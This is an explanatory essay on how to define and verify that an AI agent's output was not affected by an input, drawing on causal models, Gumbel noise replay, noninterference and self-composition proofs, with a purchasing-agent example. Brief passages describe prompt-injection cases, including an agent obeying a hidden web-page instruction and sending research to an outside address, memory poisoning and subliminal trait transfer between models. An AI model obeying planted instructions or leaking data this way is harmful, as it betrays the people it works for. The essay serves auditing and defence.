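# Counterfactual non-influence: defining and checking that an agent was not affected by an input

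## What it means for an output not to be affected by an input

An agent shows counterfactual non-influence with respect to a piece of information if it behaves as it would have behaved without that information. Here, an agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network that continues text. The program assembles the text that the model receives (the context), carries out actions such as searching the web or placing an order, and stores notes for later use. The piece of information, input X, may be an email, a retrieved web page or a set of examples used in training. A record of what the agent did is not enough to determine whether X affected it, because the answer also depends on what the agent would have done in a run that never took place. In that counterfactual run, X is absent or different, and everything that X did not cause is the same.

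People want such a definition for different reasons. Security researchers worry about instructions that strangers plant in web pages and emails. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) traces the danger to the way a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence, often separated only by wording. Discrimination law has long used the same comparison. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) explains that deciding whether an employer treated a woman worse because of her sex means comparing the actual world with a hypothetical one in which she is a man. Privacy researchers want to know what companies do with the data they collect. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) reviews several attempts to find out, including Sweeney's discovery that searches for characteristically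 black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names. And a person who asks a company to delete their data may want its effect on the company's trained models removed too.

### A purchasing agent and one email

A language model's output is random in a specific sense, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out step by step. The model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding program then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. The token joins the context and the cycle repeats. In short,

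output = f(weights, context, sampling noise),

where the weights are the numbers inside the model that training has set. If all three stay fixed, along with the numerical details of the computation, the same output comes back every time. If the noise is free to vary, the weights and context settle only a probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outputs with a probability for each, adding up to 1.

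Users of commercial services can rarely hold everything else fixed when they vary an input X. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time at temperature zero, the setting meant to make the decoder always take the top-scoring token. So if an agent does one thing with X and another without it, X may not have caused the difference.

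Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to choose between two suppliers, A and B, and the input X is an email in its context recommending B. The agent picks B with probability 0.70 with the email and 0.60 without it, given the same order, catalogue and instructions.

These figures are invented, but real agents' choices often shift more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a web shop, in more than 80,000 trials. Nudges such as a line calling the product a best seller shifted human shoppers' choices by 9.9 percentage points, about as much as in the example. Nudges, prices, ratings and product order shifted the agents' choices too, sometimes by more than 90 points. In Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection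 from 10 percent to 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Total variation distance expresses the gap between two distributions as a single number. Add up the absolute differences in probability over all possible outputs, and halve the sum:

½ × (|0.70 − 0.60| + |0.30 − 0.40|) = 0.10.

The result is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no output is possible under both. It limits how well an observer can infer from the agent's choice whether the agent got the email. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets it, and someone who sees only the choice guesses how the coin fell. The best strategy is right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Over a thousand orders, though, the same email brings B about a hundred extra sales.

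### How an input reaches an output

X can affect the output most directly through the context, and even then it may leave no visible trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, the agent acted on an instruction hidden in a web page but used its own words, so its report contained no phrase from the page. In the other, a doctored search result changed which tool the agent used, and it sent its research results to an outside address instead of running code. In the extreme case of the purchasing agent, the whole output may be the letter "B", and comparing that with the text of an email cannot show whether the email affected it.

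An input can affect an agent's later outputs through the notes the agent stores. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that saved a confidential forecast on one day and put it into a report three days later, in a session where it never opened the original document. If the purchasing agent reads the email on Monday and writes "B is reliable" in its notes, deleting the email on Tuesday leaves the note in place. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points to attacks in which a web page or document enters an agent's memory, stays there unnoticed and influences later behaviour.

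Training data affects a model's output through the weights, so if X were an article praising B in the training set, a search of the context would not find it. *Small edits, large models* (2026) links advocacy on Wikipedia, a standard part of training sets, to the values that language models express. The effect it reports is specific to animal welfare content and does not extend to unrelated topics.

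An input can also affect an agent through text written by other models. For example, another agent's summary of the email may end up in the context. A less obvious route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first showed in 2025. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and train a "student" model on the teacher's answers to unrelated queries. They then question the student about the trait. The student can have it too, most consistently when both models derive from the same original. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teacher's text consists of number sequences, yet the student often becomes more likely to name the teacher's favourite colour. A model could in principle pick up a preference for supplier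 B from text that never mentions a supplier.

### Intervening on X and observing X

Comparing logged days with such an email to days without one can show a large difference in the agent's choices even when the email had no effect. For example, a different agent might never open its mail, so that no email enters its context. Supplier B offers a discount on half of all days, and the agent picks B with probability 0.90 on discount days and 0.40 on other days. B's sales staff send their email on 80 percent of discount days and 20 percent of other days. In the logs, the agent picks B on 80 percent of days with an email and 50 percent of days without one, a gap of 0.30.

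A causal model distinguishes the two comparisons. Judea Pearl's version, which Datta and colleagues use, has background variables, whose values are set outside the model, and equations that compute each other variable from variables earlier in a fixed order. In the example, the discount is a background variable. One equation computes the email from the discount and the sales staff's habits, and another computes the choice of supplier from the discount, the email and the sampling noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models a language model agent in a similar way, with the user's prompt, the agent's action, the environment's feedback and the final report as variables.

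Observing X means selecting the days on which an email arrived, and those days tend to be discount days. Intervening on X means replacing the equation for the email with a fixed value, "present" or "absent", and leaving the other equations unchanged. Discounts then fall on half the days whichever value is set, and the agent that ignores its mail picks B with probability 0.65 in both cases. The purchasing agent's probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 are probabilities under intervention.

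Datta and colleagues prove that the two comparisons agree when X is statistically independent of the other inputs. The usual way to ensure this independence is to assign X at random. Allouah and colleagues assigned their badges at random, so they can call the resulting shifts causal. The same notion underlies the security literature. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a secret input interferes with a public output exactly when intervening on the secret input can change the distribution of the public output while the other inputs stay fixed.

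### What every definition has to settle

"The same as without the email" is still vague, partly because "without" could mean no email at all, a neutral email, or any other email that someone could have sent. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between matched headphones at the same price. When they added to one listing that each unit has a serial number printed on its housing, the model chose that listing in close to 100 percent of trials. Compared with no added sentence, then, a sentence with no evident bearing on quality had a very large influence, although a price rise of about 2 percent was enough to cancel it. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a premium of 12.9 percent against a bare listing, and 10.6 percent against a listing with a neutral sentence of similar length. Buecheler and colleagues therefore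 treat the comparator as part of what they are estimating, which seems right. The most demanding test allows any replacement email, so the purchasing agent would have to make the same choice after an email recommending B as after one recommending A. An agent could easily fail this test even if deleting the email would not change its choice.

A definition must also specify whether to compare individual outputs or whole distributions of outputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compares individual outputs. It removes a piece of information and samples four fresh answers. The information counts as influential if the original answer agreed with it and at most one of the four does. If three or four agree, it counts as not influential, and if two do, the case is left unscored. This rule distinguishes an answer that depends on the information from one that agrees with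 it but would have been given anyway. Suppose, though, that the purchasing agent read the email and picked B, and that each fresh run without the email yields B with probability 0.60. The rule then returns "influential" about 18 percent of the time, "not influential" about 48 percent of the time, and no verdict otherwise. The rule works well for information that flips an answer outright. For a shift from 0.60 to 0.70, the verdict is mostly luck, and comparing whole distributions makes more sense.

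When the input is training data, one can also compare the models' weights, which can give a different answer from comparing their behaviour. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models from scratch in matched runs that differed only in one row of text in one batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a given passage of ordinary prose predicted it measurably better than matched models that had not. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this difference, but the weights of matched models were 44.1 percent as far apart as those of two runs with different random starting points.

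Yet the models at the two ends of that displacement were close to interchangeable. Speck and Shepard walked in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how much prediction worsened on the way; the rise was only 3.0 percent of the rise between runs with different starting points. Did the passage affect the model? By its weights, plainly. By its behaviour, yes at step 250 and not detectably at the end. (For one of the two prose passages the final test was too coarse to pick up an effect even as large as the early one, so its null result carries little weight.)

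The definition must also specify how close counts as the same. Under exact equality, 0.70 against 0.60 fails, and so does 0.6001 against 0.6000. A tolerance needs a specified size and a reason for choosing it, and it may apply to only part of the behaviour. Alpay and Alpay, for example, bound how much X can change the probability of a prohibited event, such as leaking a secret or using a forbidden tool, compared with a benign replacement for X. If company policy permits both suppliers, the purchasing agent passes that test despite its shift of 0.10.

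Finally, a claim of non-influence may cover this run, the average over some set of situations, or every possible combination of inputs. These claims can differ widely. Buecheler and colleagues found that the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price premium of 19.8 percent on headphones but only 1.9 percent on coffee machines. Someone who tested it only on coffee machines would have judged it nearly harmless. An average can also hide influence entirely. If large and small orders are equally common, an email that raises the chance of B by 0.10 on large orders and lowers it by 0.10 on small ones leaves the overall rate unchanged.

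Four standards dominate research and practice, and they define non-influence differently. Noninterference, from computer security, requires the output, or its distribution, to stay the same for every value of X when the other inputs are fixed. Differential privacy, from the analysis of personal data, limits how much adding, removing or changing one unit of input can shift the output distribution. The retraining standard, from research on making trained models forget data, requires a model to have the same distribution as one trained from scratch without the examples in question. Context removal means producing the output from a context that does not contain X. For the purchasing agent, this means deleting the email before the agent chooses.

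## Whether X changed this particular output

Suppose the purchasing agent has read the email and ordered from supplier B, and a manager asks whether the email was responsible. Answering no means claiming that, in this run, the agent would still have picked B without the email. Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test, because it checks whether the result would have happened but for the event.

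Philosophers have built theories of causation on the same comparison. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains the claim that event c caused event e by the conditional "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The best-known such theory is David Lewis's, from 1973. According to the encyclopedia's current entry, whether such a conditional is true depends on how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Roughly, the email made the difference if the agent picks A in the worlds that are most like ours except that the email is missing.

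Judea Pearl's version computes the answer from a causal model. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The first step infers the background variables from what actually happened. The second sets the email to "absent". The third recomputes everything downstream, keeping the background variables at their inferred values, so if B was offering a discount that day, the discount stays. The counterfactual concerns that one day, whereas an intervention alone would average over days with and without a discount.

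### Duplicate, pre-empting and cancelling emails

Suppose a deterministic agent picks A by default, but picks B if it has read at least one email recommending B. If it reads two such emails, it picks B, and it would still have done so without either one of them. By the but-for test, neither email influenced the choice, yet with no emails the agent would have picked A. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A dishonest supplier can exploit it by sending every message twice, so that neither copy counts as an influence under the test. Duplicate articles in a training set cause the same problem for memorization scores, which compare models trained with and without one example.

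In a case of pre-emption, one email causes the agent's choice, and another would have caused the same choice if the first had been missing. Suppose the agent opens its mail in order of arrival and places the order as soon as it finds a recommendation. It reads the first email, orders B, and never opens the second. Without the first email, it would have opened the second and ordered B anyway. The first email therefore passes the but-for test for non-influence too, although the agent read it and acted on it. Doubts about how his theory handled pre-emption led Lewis to propose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fairly radical revision.

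Influences can also cancel out. Suppose the agent keeps a score and picks B whenever B's score is above zero. The score starts at 1. The email adds 2, but because it comes from outside the company, the agent's program also inserts a warning about unsolicited offers, which subtracts 2. The score ends at 1, so the agent picks B, as it would have without the email.

For an agent without randomness, "same output without X" is necessary for "X had no influence" but not sufficient. Even if the choice would have been the same, X may have been one of two sufficient causes, the cause that actually operated while a backup did not, or the source of two effects that happened to balance. Whether these possibilities matter depends on why someone is asking. A manager deciding whether to cancel the order may care only that the company would have bought from B regardless. A security team wants to know whether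 the agent does what strangers tell it, as it did in the pre-emption case.

### Removing inputs together

The obvious fix is to remove several inputs at once. This handles the duplicates. When both emails are removed, the agent picks A, so the pair had an influence. It works badly for pre-emption, where the smallest set of emails whose removal changes the choice is again the pair, so this test treats an email the agent never opened the same as the one it obeyed. It also doesn't help with the cancelling warning, because there is only one email to remove, and removing it also removes the warning.

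Removing all the suspicious emails at once can also miss an influence. Suppose the score starts at −1, so the agent picks A by default, and one email adds 2 while a second subtracts 2. The agent picks A whether both emails are present or both are removed. It picks B only if the tester removes the second email and keeps the first. A thorough tester has to try removing every combination of emails, and for 20 emails there are 1,048,575 combinations.

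More refined definitions let the tester hold other facts fixed while removing X. Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a family of these, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) contains the simplest. Under it, the tester may hold any other variables at their actual values, and the cause is the smallest set of events whose change then alters the outcome. In the pre-emption case, the tester keeps the second email unopened and removes the first. The agent then picks A, so the first email is a cause by itself, and the second is not part of any cause. In the cancellation case, the tester holds the warning fixed and removes the email. The score drops to −1 and the agent picks A, so the email contributed to the choice of B. Duplicate emails are each only part of a joint cause.

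Others would count each duplicate as a cause. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. A set that includes just one of the emails is sufficient for B but would not be without that email, so each email counts. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proved that causes under a definition built on this test are always single events, and gave conditions under which that definition agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead erase the information about whether the effect occurs and then check whether the effect follows from the cause, as B does from either email.

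*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* concedes that no argument will show that one such definition is right, only that it is useful. For auditing an agent, freezing intermediate facts seems the most useful of these ideas, but it requires a record of those facts and a way to force them in a second run. The program around the model can log which emails it opened and which warnings it inserted. But everything between reading two emails and writing "B" happens inside a neural network, which has no ready-made list of steps to freeze.

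### Holding the randomness fixed

Real agents sample their outputs, so even the plain but-for question has no answer until we specify how the counterfactual treats the randomness. The agent in the earlier example picks B with probability 0.70 with the email and 0.60 without it.

A sampler might draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick B if the number is below B's probability. If the counterfactual run uses the same number, the two choices differ only when it lies between 0.60 and 0.70, which happens in 10 percent of runs. If the counterfactual run gets a fresh number, they differ in 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 46 percent of runs. A different program could use the same number in both runs but pick B for numbers below 0.70 with the email and above 0.40 without it. B's probabilities would still be 0.70 and 0.60, but the two choices would agree only between 0.40 and 0.70, so they would differ in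 70 percent of runs.

The manager is asking only about the case where the agent got the email and picked B. The last column gives the chance that, in that case, it would have picked A without the email.

| How the two runs share randomness | Runs in which the choice differs | Chance of A without the email, given B with it |
|---|---|---|
| Same number, natural order | 10% | 14% |
| Independent numbers | 46% | 40% |
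| Least favourable pairing | 70% | 57% |

Replay tests, which run the agent again without X, can estimate the 0.70 and the 0.60 to any desired precision, but they cannot distinguish these three rows because the probabilities are the same in all of them. From the probabilities alone, we can conclude only that the answer lies between 14 and 57 percent.

It is sometimes impossible to tell from an agent's output distributions whether an input changed a particular output. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a two-output example in which the probability that it did can be 0 or 1, depending on the hidden mechanism. Suppose an agent picks A or B with equal probability, whether or not an email arrives. Two different programs could produce this behavior. One uses its random number the same way in both cases, so the email never changes the choice, while the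 other reverses how the number maps to a choice when the email is present, so the email always changes it.

### Replaying Gumbel noise

Even if the runs with and without the email share the same random number, with more than two options the result depends on the order in which the sampler lists them. Suppose there is a third supplier, C, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 without the email and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 with it. The sampler lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the option on which its number falls. The email changes the choice in 10 percent of runs if the order is A, B, C, and in 20 percent if it is A, C, B.

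In 2024 two groups independently proposed a convention that does not depend on the order. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, both rely on an old method of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampler takes the logarithm of each.
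2. For every token separately, the sampler draws a noise value from the Gumbel distribution. It can do this by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u).
3. The sampler adds the noise to the log-probabilities and outputs the token with the largest sum. Each token then comes out with exactly the probability that the model gave it.
4. To find the counterfactual output, the operator changes the context, lets the model recompute the probabilities, and adds the same noise values as before.

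Suppose the noise is 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B. With the email, A scores ln 0.30 + 0.90 = −0.30 and B scores ln 0.70 + 0.30 = −0.06, so the agent picks B. Without the email, A scores ln 0.40 + 0.90 = −0.02 and B scores ln 0.60 + 0.30 = −0.21, so the agent picks A. The email therefore changed the choice in this run. Over all runs, the email changes the two-supplier agent's choice 10 percent of the time, the same as with the shared number. With three suppliers, it changes the choice 10.9 percent of the time, whatever their order.

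The method also has a property called counterfactual stability. When the context changes, another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's, or shrunk by a smaller one. So an email that makes B more likely and A less likely cannot change the choice from B to A.

The operator needs the noise from the original run. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, while Ravfogel and colleagues reconstruct the noise from a finished text. For each token, they draw a plausible value for the winning sum of score and noise, draw the losing sums from a distribution cut off just below it, and subtract the model's scores. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a spread of counterfactuals. For a purchasing agent that picked B after the email, about 14 percent of the counterfactual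 choices would be A.

### What the replays found

A small change to a text can alter what comes much later, even when the sampling noise stays fixed. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence, and replayed the noise. The story stayed the same for a while but ended with a reunion instead of a lonely voyage. When they deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed. They then replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions and found that, on average, replayed continuations were closer to the originals than fresh ones were. An ordinary sampler that reused its random numbers also produced closer continuations than fresh runs did, though the improvement was smaller than with Gumbel noise. How much of an output a change seems to affect therefore depends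 partly on the sampler.

The same goes for the number of cases an input seems to affect. When Llama 3 8B invented census records, men and women had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues switched the sex in each record and replayed the rest, and for most of the men, income stayed the same or fell. The replay showed an effect that was not visible in the medians. But the share of records that change can differ between the rows of the table above, so this result depends on both the model and the use of Gumbel noise.

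Ravfogel and colleagues used reconstructed noise to study changes to a model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed texts that the unedited model had written from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. Those texts were unlikely to involve the Louvre, yet the replayed versions differed from the originals by a normalized edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Of the replayed sentences that had originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent now placed it in Rome and the rest still had it in Paris.

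An agent's environment is also a source of randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* extends the replay to an agent that configures a mobile phone network. The operator knows the model's noise but not the network's, so a second neural network estimates the network's noise from the observed results and feeds it to a simulator. In 100 test cases, the average error in predicting the network's throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an independent run on the real system, which in this experiment was an emulator. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. The experiment defines the true counterfactual as a rerun with the same random seed. It shows that the method can recover that result without access to the real system, but doesn't test whether a same-seed rerun is the right definition. A purchasing agent would be harder to simulate, because its environment includes salespeople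 who answer its emails.

### Whether a sampling model has a counterfactual output

Beckers objects that the Gumbel method assumes a deterministic mechanism that the model does not have. One can treat a language model literally, as software whose random numbers come from a seed. If the seed is the time of day, then what the model would have written without the email depends on the second at which someone pressed the button, which is of no interest. If one instead treats the model as its designers intend, as something that gives true probabilities, Beckers proves that the actual output carries no information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The counterfactual distribution is then the distribution of a fresh run, and the manager's answer is 40 percent. The Gumbel method fits neither reading, because it substitutes a new sampler to keep counterfactual outputs close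 to actual ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities do not determine its counterfactuals, but defend Gumbel noise as a simple choice with a long history in the study of decisions. If a chooser adds independent noise from one fixed distribution to each option's score and picks the option with the largest sum, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, makes closeness to the original an adjustable setting. This is useful for rewriting essays, but it would be strange if such a setting determined whether an email had influenced an agent.

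Still, the fresh-run reading is a poor basis for claims of non-influence. Beckers considers a model that outputs one of 1,000 values with equal probability whatever the prompt. The prompt has no influence, but a fresh run with a different prompt gives a different output 99.9 percent of the time. On that reading, the output without X can differ even when X had no influence. Replaying the same Gumbel noise gives the same output every time, as it should.

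Beckers also offers a way to favour close outputs without Gumbel noise, by taking the fresh-run distribution and excluding every output that counterfactual stability rules out. This method gives the wrong overall probability for the purchasing agent. A run that picked B with the email has a 40 percent chance of picking A without it, while a run that picked A is certain to pick A again. Averaged over all runs, the agent would pick A without the email with probability 0.58, but the true probability is 0.40, which is the average that Gumbel noise gives.

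The dispute matters less for people who run their own agents. If the operator's sampler uses Gumbel noise and saves it, the replayed output is what that software would have produced, apart from hardware quirks. But the verdict then depends on the sampler as well as the model, so two companies could run the same model on the same email, with identical probabilities, and correctly reach different conclusions about whether the email changed the order.

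### Comparing what the actions mean

Replaying noise token by token can also favour the same token when its meaning has changed. Suppose the agent answers with the number of an option, and removing the email changes the order of the list, so that "1" means supplier B with the email and supplier A without it. Noise that favoured B in the original run then favours A in the replay. Pona and colleagues give the example of a game character that chose option 2, to hide from a bear. In the counterfactual, the character faces a lion and option 2 means confronting it, so token-level replay makes the character more likely to confront the lion.

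Pona and colleagues' alternative, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as "cautious" or "supplier B". The method infers the noise behind the observed meaning, works out which meanings are likely in the changed situation, and then samples actions with those meanings. It needs only samples from the model, so it works with commercial services that don't give access to the model's internals. Pona and colleagues prove that, on average, the sampled actions follow the agent's real distribution in the changed situation.

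In one experiment, researchers altered GPT2-XL's internal representations so that its biographies of men would read like biographies of women. The subject's most probable profession changed in 4 percent of 250 biographies, compared with 40 percent under token-level replay. In another experiment, they changed the last token of Reddit comments, and the emotion of Llama-3.2-1B's continuation changed in 5 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent under replay. The gap was narrower when another language model identified the categories, at 41 percent compared with 67 percent.

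The method conditions on the profession or the emotion, and the experiments measure how often that same feature survives, so these results show that the method works as designed. They are not evidence that the model would "really" have kept the profession. The method still requires a choice of noise mechanism, now for meanings instead of tokens.

For the purchasing agent, though, the right meaning variable is clearly the supplier, and the wording of the order can vary freely. But if the email creates an option, for instance by telling the agent that supplier C exists, token-level replay has no counterpart for C's noise in the run without the email. Pona and colleagues ran into this problem in their game experiments, where the number of options varied between scenes, and they had to fill in zeros for the missing noise to run the token-level method.

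## Noninterference: the same output whatever the input

Security researchers avoid most of these puzzles by considering all of an agent's possible runs instead of just one. They ask whether any email, in any circumstances, could change which supplier the agent picks. If none could, the agent satisfies noninterference with respect to its email.

The idea predates the term "noninterference". Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, studied programs that copy data between variables. Cohen said that variable b strongly depends on variable a if there are two starting states that differ only in a, and running the same operations from both leaves b with different values. For example, b depends on a in the instruction "if a is true, set b to x". When a is false, the instruction does nothing and no information appears to flow from a to b, but someone who notices that b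 has not changed can infer that a is false. Earlier writers gave such cases their own names, but Cohen's definition covers them without special treatment because it compares the results of two runs instead of tracking what flowed in either. Similarly, a purchasing agent that switches suppliers only when an email reports a strike depends on its mail even on days without a strike.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference as a way to write security policies. Its model is a machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands leaves the second group's outputs unchanged. A typical use is to keep secrets from people without clearance. With a purchasing agent, the aim is to keep a stranger's text from influencing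 a decision that is the company's to make. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the same definition serves both purposes.

### The definition for deterministic and randomized agents

Let out(x, z) be what an observer sees the agent do when input X has the value x and all the other inputs, such as the order, the catalogue and the company's instructions, have the values z. A deterministic agent satisfies noninterference if

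out(x, z) = out(x′, z) for all x, x′ and z.

This version counts "no email" as one of the values of X and compares every pair of values. Goguen and Meseguer compare each run only with the run in which X is missing. The two requirements are equivalent. If every email gives the same output as no email, then any two emails give the same output as each other.

Most agents sample their outputs, so for them the comparison is between probabilities. Let P(o; x, z) be the probability of output o when someone sets X to x and the other inputs to z. Probabilistic noninterference requires

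P(o; x, z) = P(o; x′, z) for all o, x, x′ and z.

Differential privacy amounts to the same thing when the shift it permits is zero.

The output o is everything the observer sees from start to finish, which matters when an agent acts more than once. Suppose an agent places two orders, each equally likely to go to supplier A or B. Without the email it chooses afresh each time, and with the email it always repeats its first choice. Each order on its own has the same probabilities either way, but the sequence "A, then B" has probability 0.25 without the email and 0 with it. The email may still affect things the observer does not see. If the output is the choice of supplier, the agent may copy the email into its private notes, as long as the notes never affect an order.

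The purchasing agent violates noninterference because, for at least one order and catalogue, it picks B with probability 0.70 after the email and 0.60 without it. To satisfy the definition, it would have to pick B with the same probability whatever the email said, even if the email offered half price. This requirement is reasonable for mail from strangers but unworkable for mail the agent is supposed to act on, because an agent that takes up a discount announced in a supplier's email violates noninterference even when finding discounts is part of its job.

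### Every email and every setting of the other inputs

The but-for test compares one actual run with one alternative. Noninterference covers all values of X and z, so it rules out even effects that cancel on average. An email with opposite effects on large and small orders counts as interfering, because order size is part of z and the definition compares large orders only with large orders.

A claim of noninterference has to specify which inputs it covers. In one of Cohen's examples, a program divides a by 20, drops the remainder and stores the result in b. In general b depends on a, but if a never reaches 20, b is always 0. Similarly, an agent might satisfy noninterference for short emails and violate it for very long ones that push the company's instructions out of its context.

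Because z includes the other emails, duplicates can no longer hide each other's influence. An agent that picks B after at least one recommendation still picks B when either of two copies is removed. But z also covers the case where the second copy never arrived, and in that case the first copy determines the order, so noninterference fails. It also fails for two emails that cancel each other, for the same reason.

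Twenty proofs, one for each email, are enough to show that no combination of 20 emails can affect the output. Each proof must show that changing one email never changes the output, whatever the other 19 contain. Any set of 20 emails can be turned into any other by changing one email at a time, and the output stays the same at every step, so the 1,048,575 combinations don't have to be checked separately.

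Because noninterference is this broad, it doesn't distinguish an input that caused the output from one that was pre-empted. The email that the agent obeyed and the one it never opened both interfere, because the second would have decided the order if the first had not arrived. This is the right result for a security team, since the agent obeys whichever stranger's email arrives first, but it doesn't tell a manager which email caused today's order.

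The agent's program computes the automatic warning from the email, so the warning is not one of the other inputs and the definition does not hold it fixed. In the earlier example, the agent fails noninterference because a weaker recommendation, which added 1 to B's score instead of 2, would leave that score at 0 and send the order to A. If the warning always subtracted exactly what the email had added, the choice would never depend on the email and the agent would pass. The email would still have contributed to the choice under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but noninterference concerns only inputs and outputs, so influences that always cancel inside the agent do not count.

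Probabilistic noninterference also permits influences that randomness hides completely. The program that picks A or B with equal probability, but reverses its use of the random number when an email is present, satisfies the definition. The choice alone reveals nothing about the email, but someone who also knows the random number can always tell whether one arrived. If outsiders can learn the random numbers, those numbers belong in z and the deterministic definition applies. The program fails that definition.

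### Why a log of one run is not enough

An auditor can check some security rules one run at a time. An example in Clarkson and Schneider (2009), *Hyperproperties*, is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A system obeys this rule exactly when each of its possible runs does.

A rule that allows or forbids each run separately cannot express noninterference. Suppose an email can recommend A or B. An agent that always picks A satisfies noninterference, and so does an agent that always picks B, so the rule would have to allow both choices after either email. It would then allow every possible run, including those of an agent that violates noninterference by doing whatever the email recommends.

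Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Noninterference is one of the simpler hyperproperties for a deterministic agent, since two runs can refute it if the order and catalogue are the same, the emails differ, and the agent chooses different suppliers. Two such runs are not enough to refute it for a randomized agent, because the choices may differ by chance.

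Some definitions for systems with unpredictable behaviour compare only which outputs are possible, not how probable they are. These definitions are too weak for language models. The purchasing agent can pick either supplier with or without the email, so it would pass even if the email changed how likely it was to pick each one.

Clarkson and Schneider point out that a guarantee of this kind can also be lost when a design is implemented. Suppose a design allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and does not specify how it chooses, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit follows the design but reveals the secret. A proof about an agent design in which the language model "may answer anything" could fail in the same way once a particular model is used. Clarkson and Schneider prove that implementing a design preserves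 a hyperproperty if every violation of it shows up in some finite set of partial runs.

### Proving it with two copies of the program

Standard program verifiers prove statements about single runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, put noninterference into that form by placing two copies of a program inside a larger one. For the program around the purchasing agent's language model, the steps would be as follows:

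1. Copy the program and rename every variable in the copy, so that "email" becomes "email′" and "choice" becomes "choice′".
2. Join the two into one program that runs the original and then the copy.
3. Assume that both copies start with the same order, catalogue and instructions. Assume nothing about email and email′.
4. Prove that choice = choice′ at the end.

Each run of the joined program contains two runs of the agent, so a statement about every run of the joined program covers every pair of the agent's runs. Clarkson and Schneider generalize the method to any hyperproperty that k runs are always enough to refute, which a verifier can treat as an ordinary property of k copies of the program running side by side.

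Self-composition accepts some harmless programs that cruder checks reject. For example, the usual type systems for information flow reject a program that sets its output to a secret and then overwrites it with 0, even though the program reveals nothing. But the proof problem that self-composition produces is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case.

For a randomized agent, the verifier can give both copies the same random numbers. If the copies then always make the same choice, their probabilities are the same too. But a program that outputs a fair random bit on one input and the reverse of that bit on the other fails this check, even though its probabilities never change.

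*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes another method, which goes back to Goguen and Meseguer and checks single steps instead of whole runs. The prover first decides when two internal states of the agent look alike, for instance when they agree on everything outside a quarantined mail folder. The prover must then show three things: (1) states that look alike give the same output, (2) taking the same step from two states that look alike leaves them looking alike, and (3) a step that handles X leaves the state looking as it did before. By induction on the number of steps, the run with X and the run without it look alike throughout, so their outputs agree. An agent that reads an email on Monday and writes "B is reliable" in its general notes breaks the third condition on Monday, before any order has changed.

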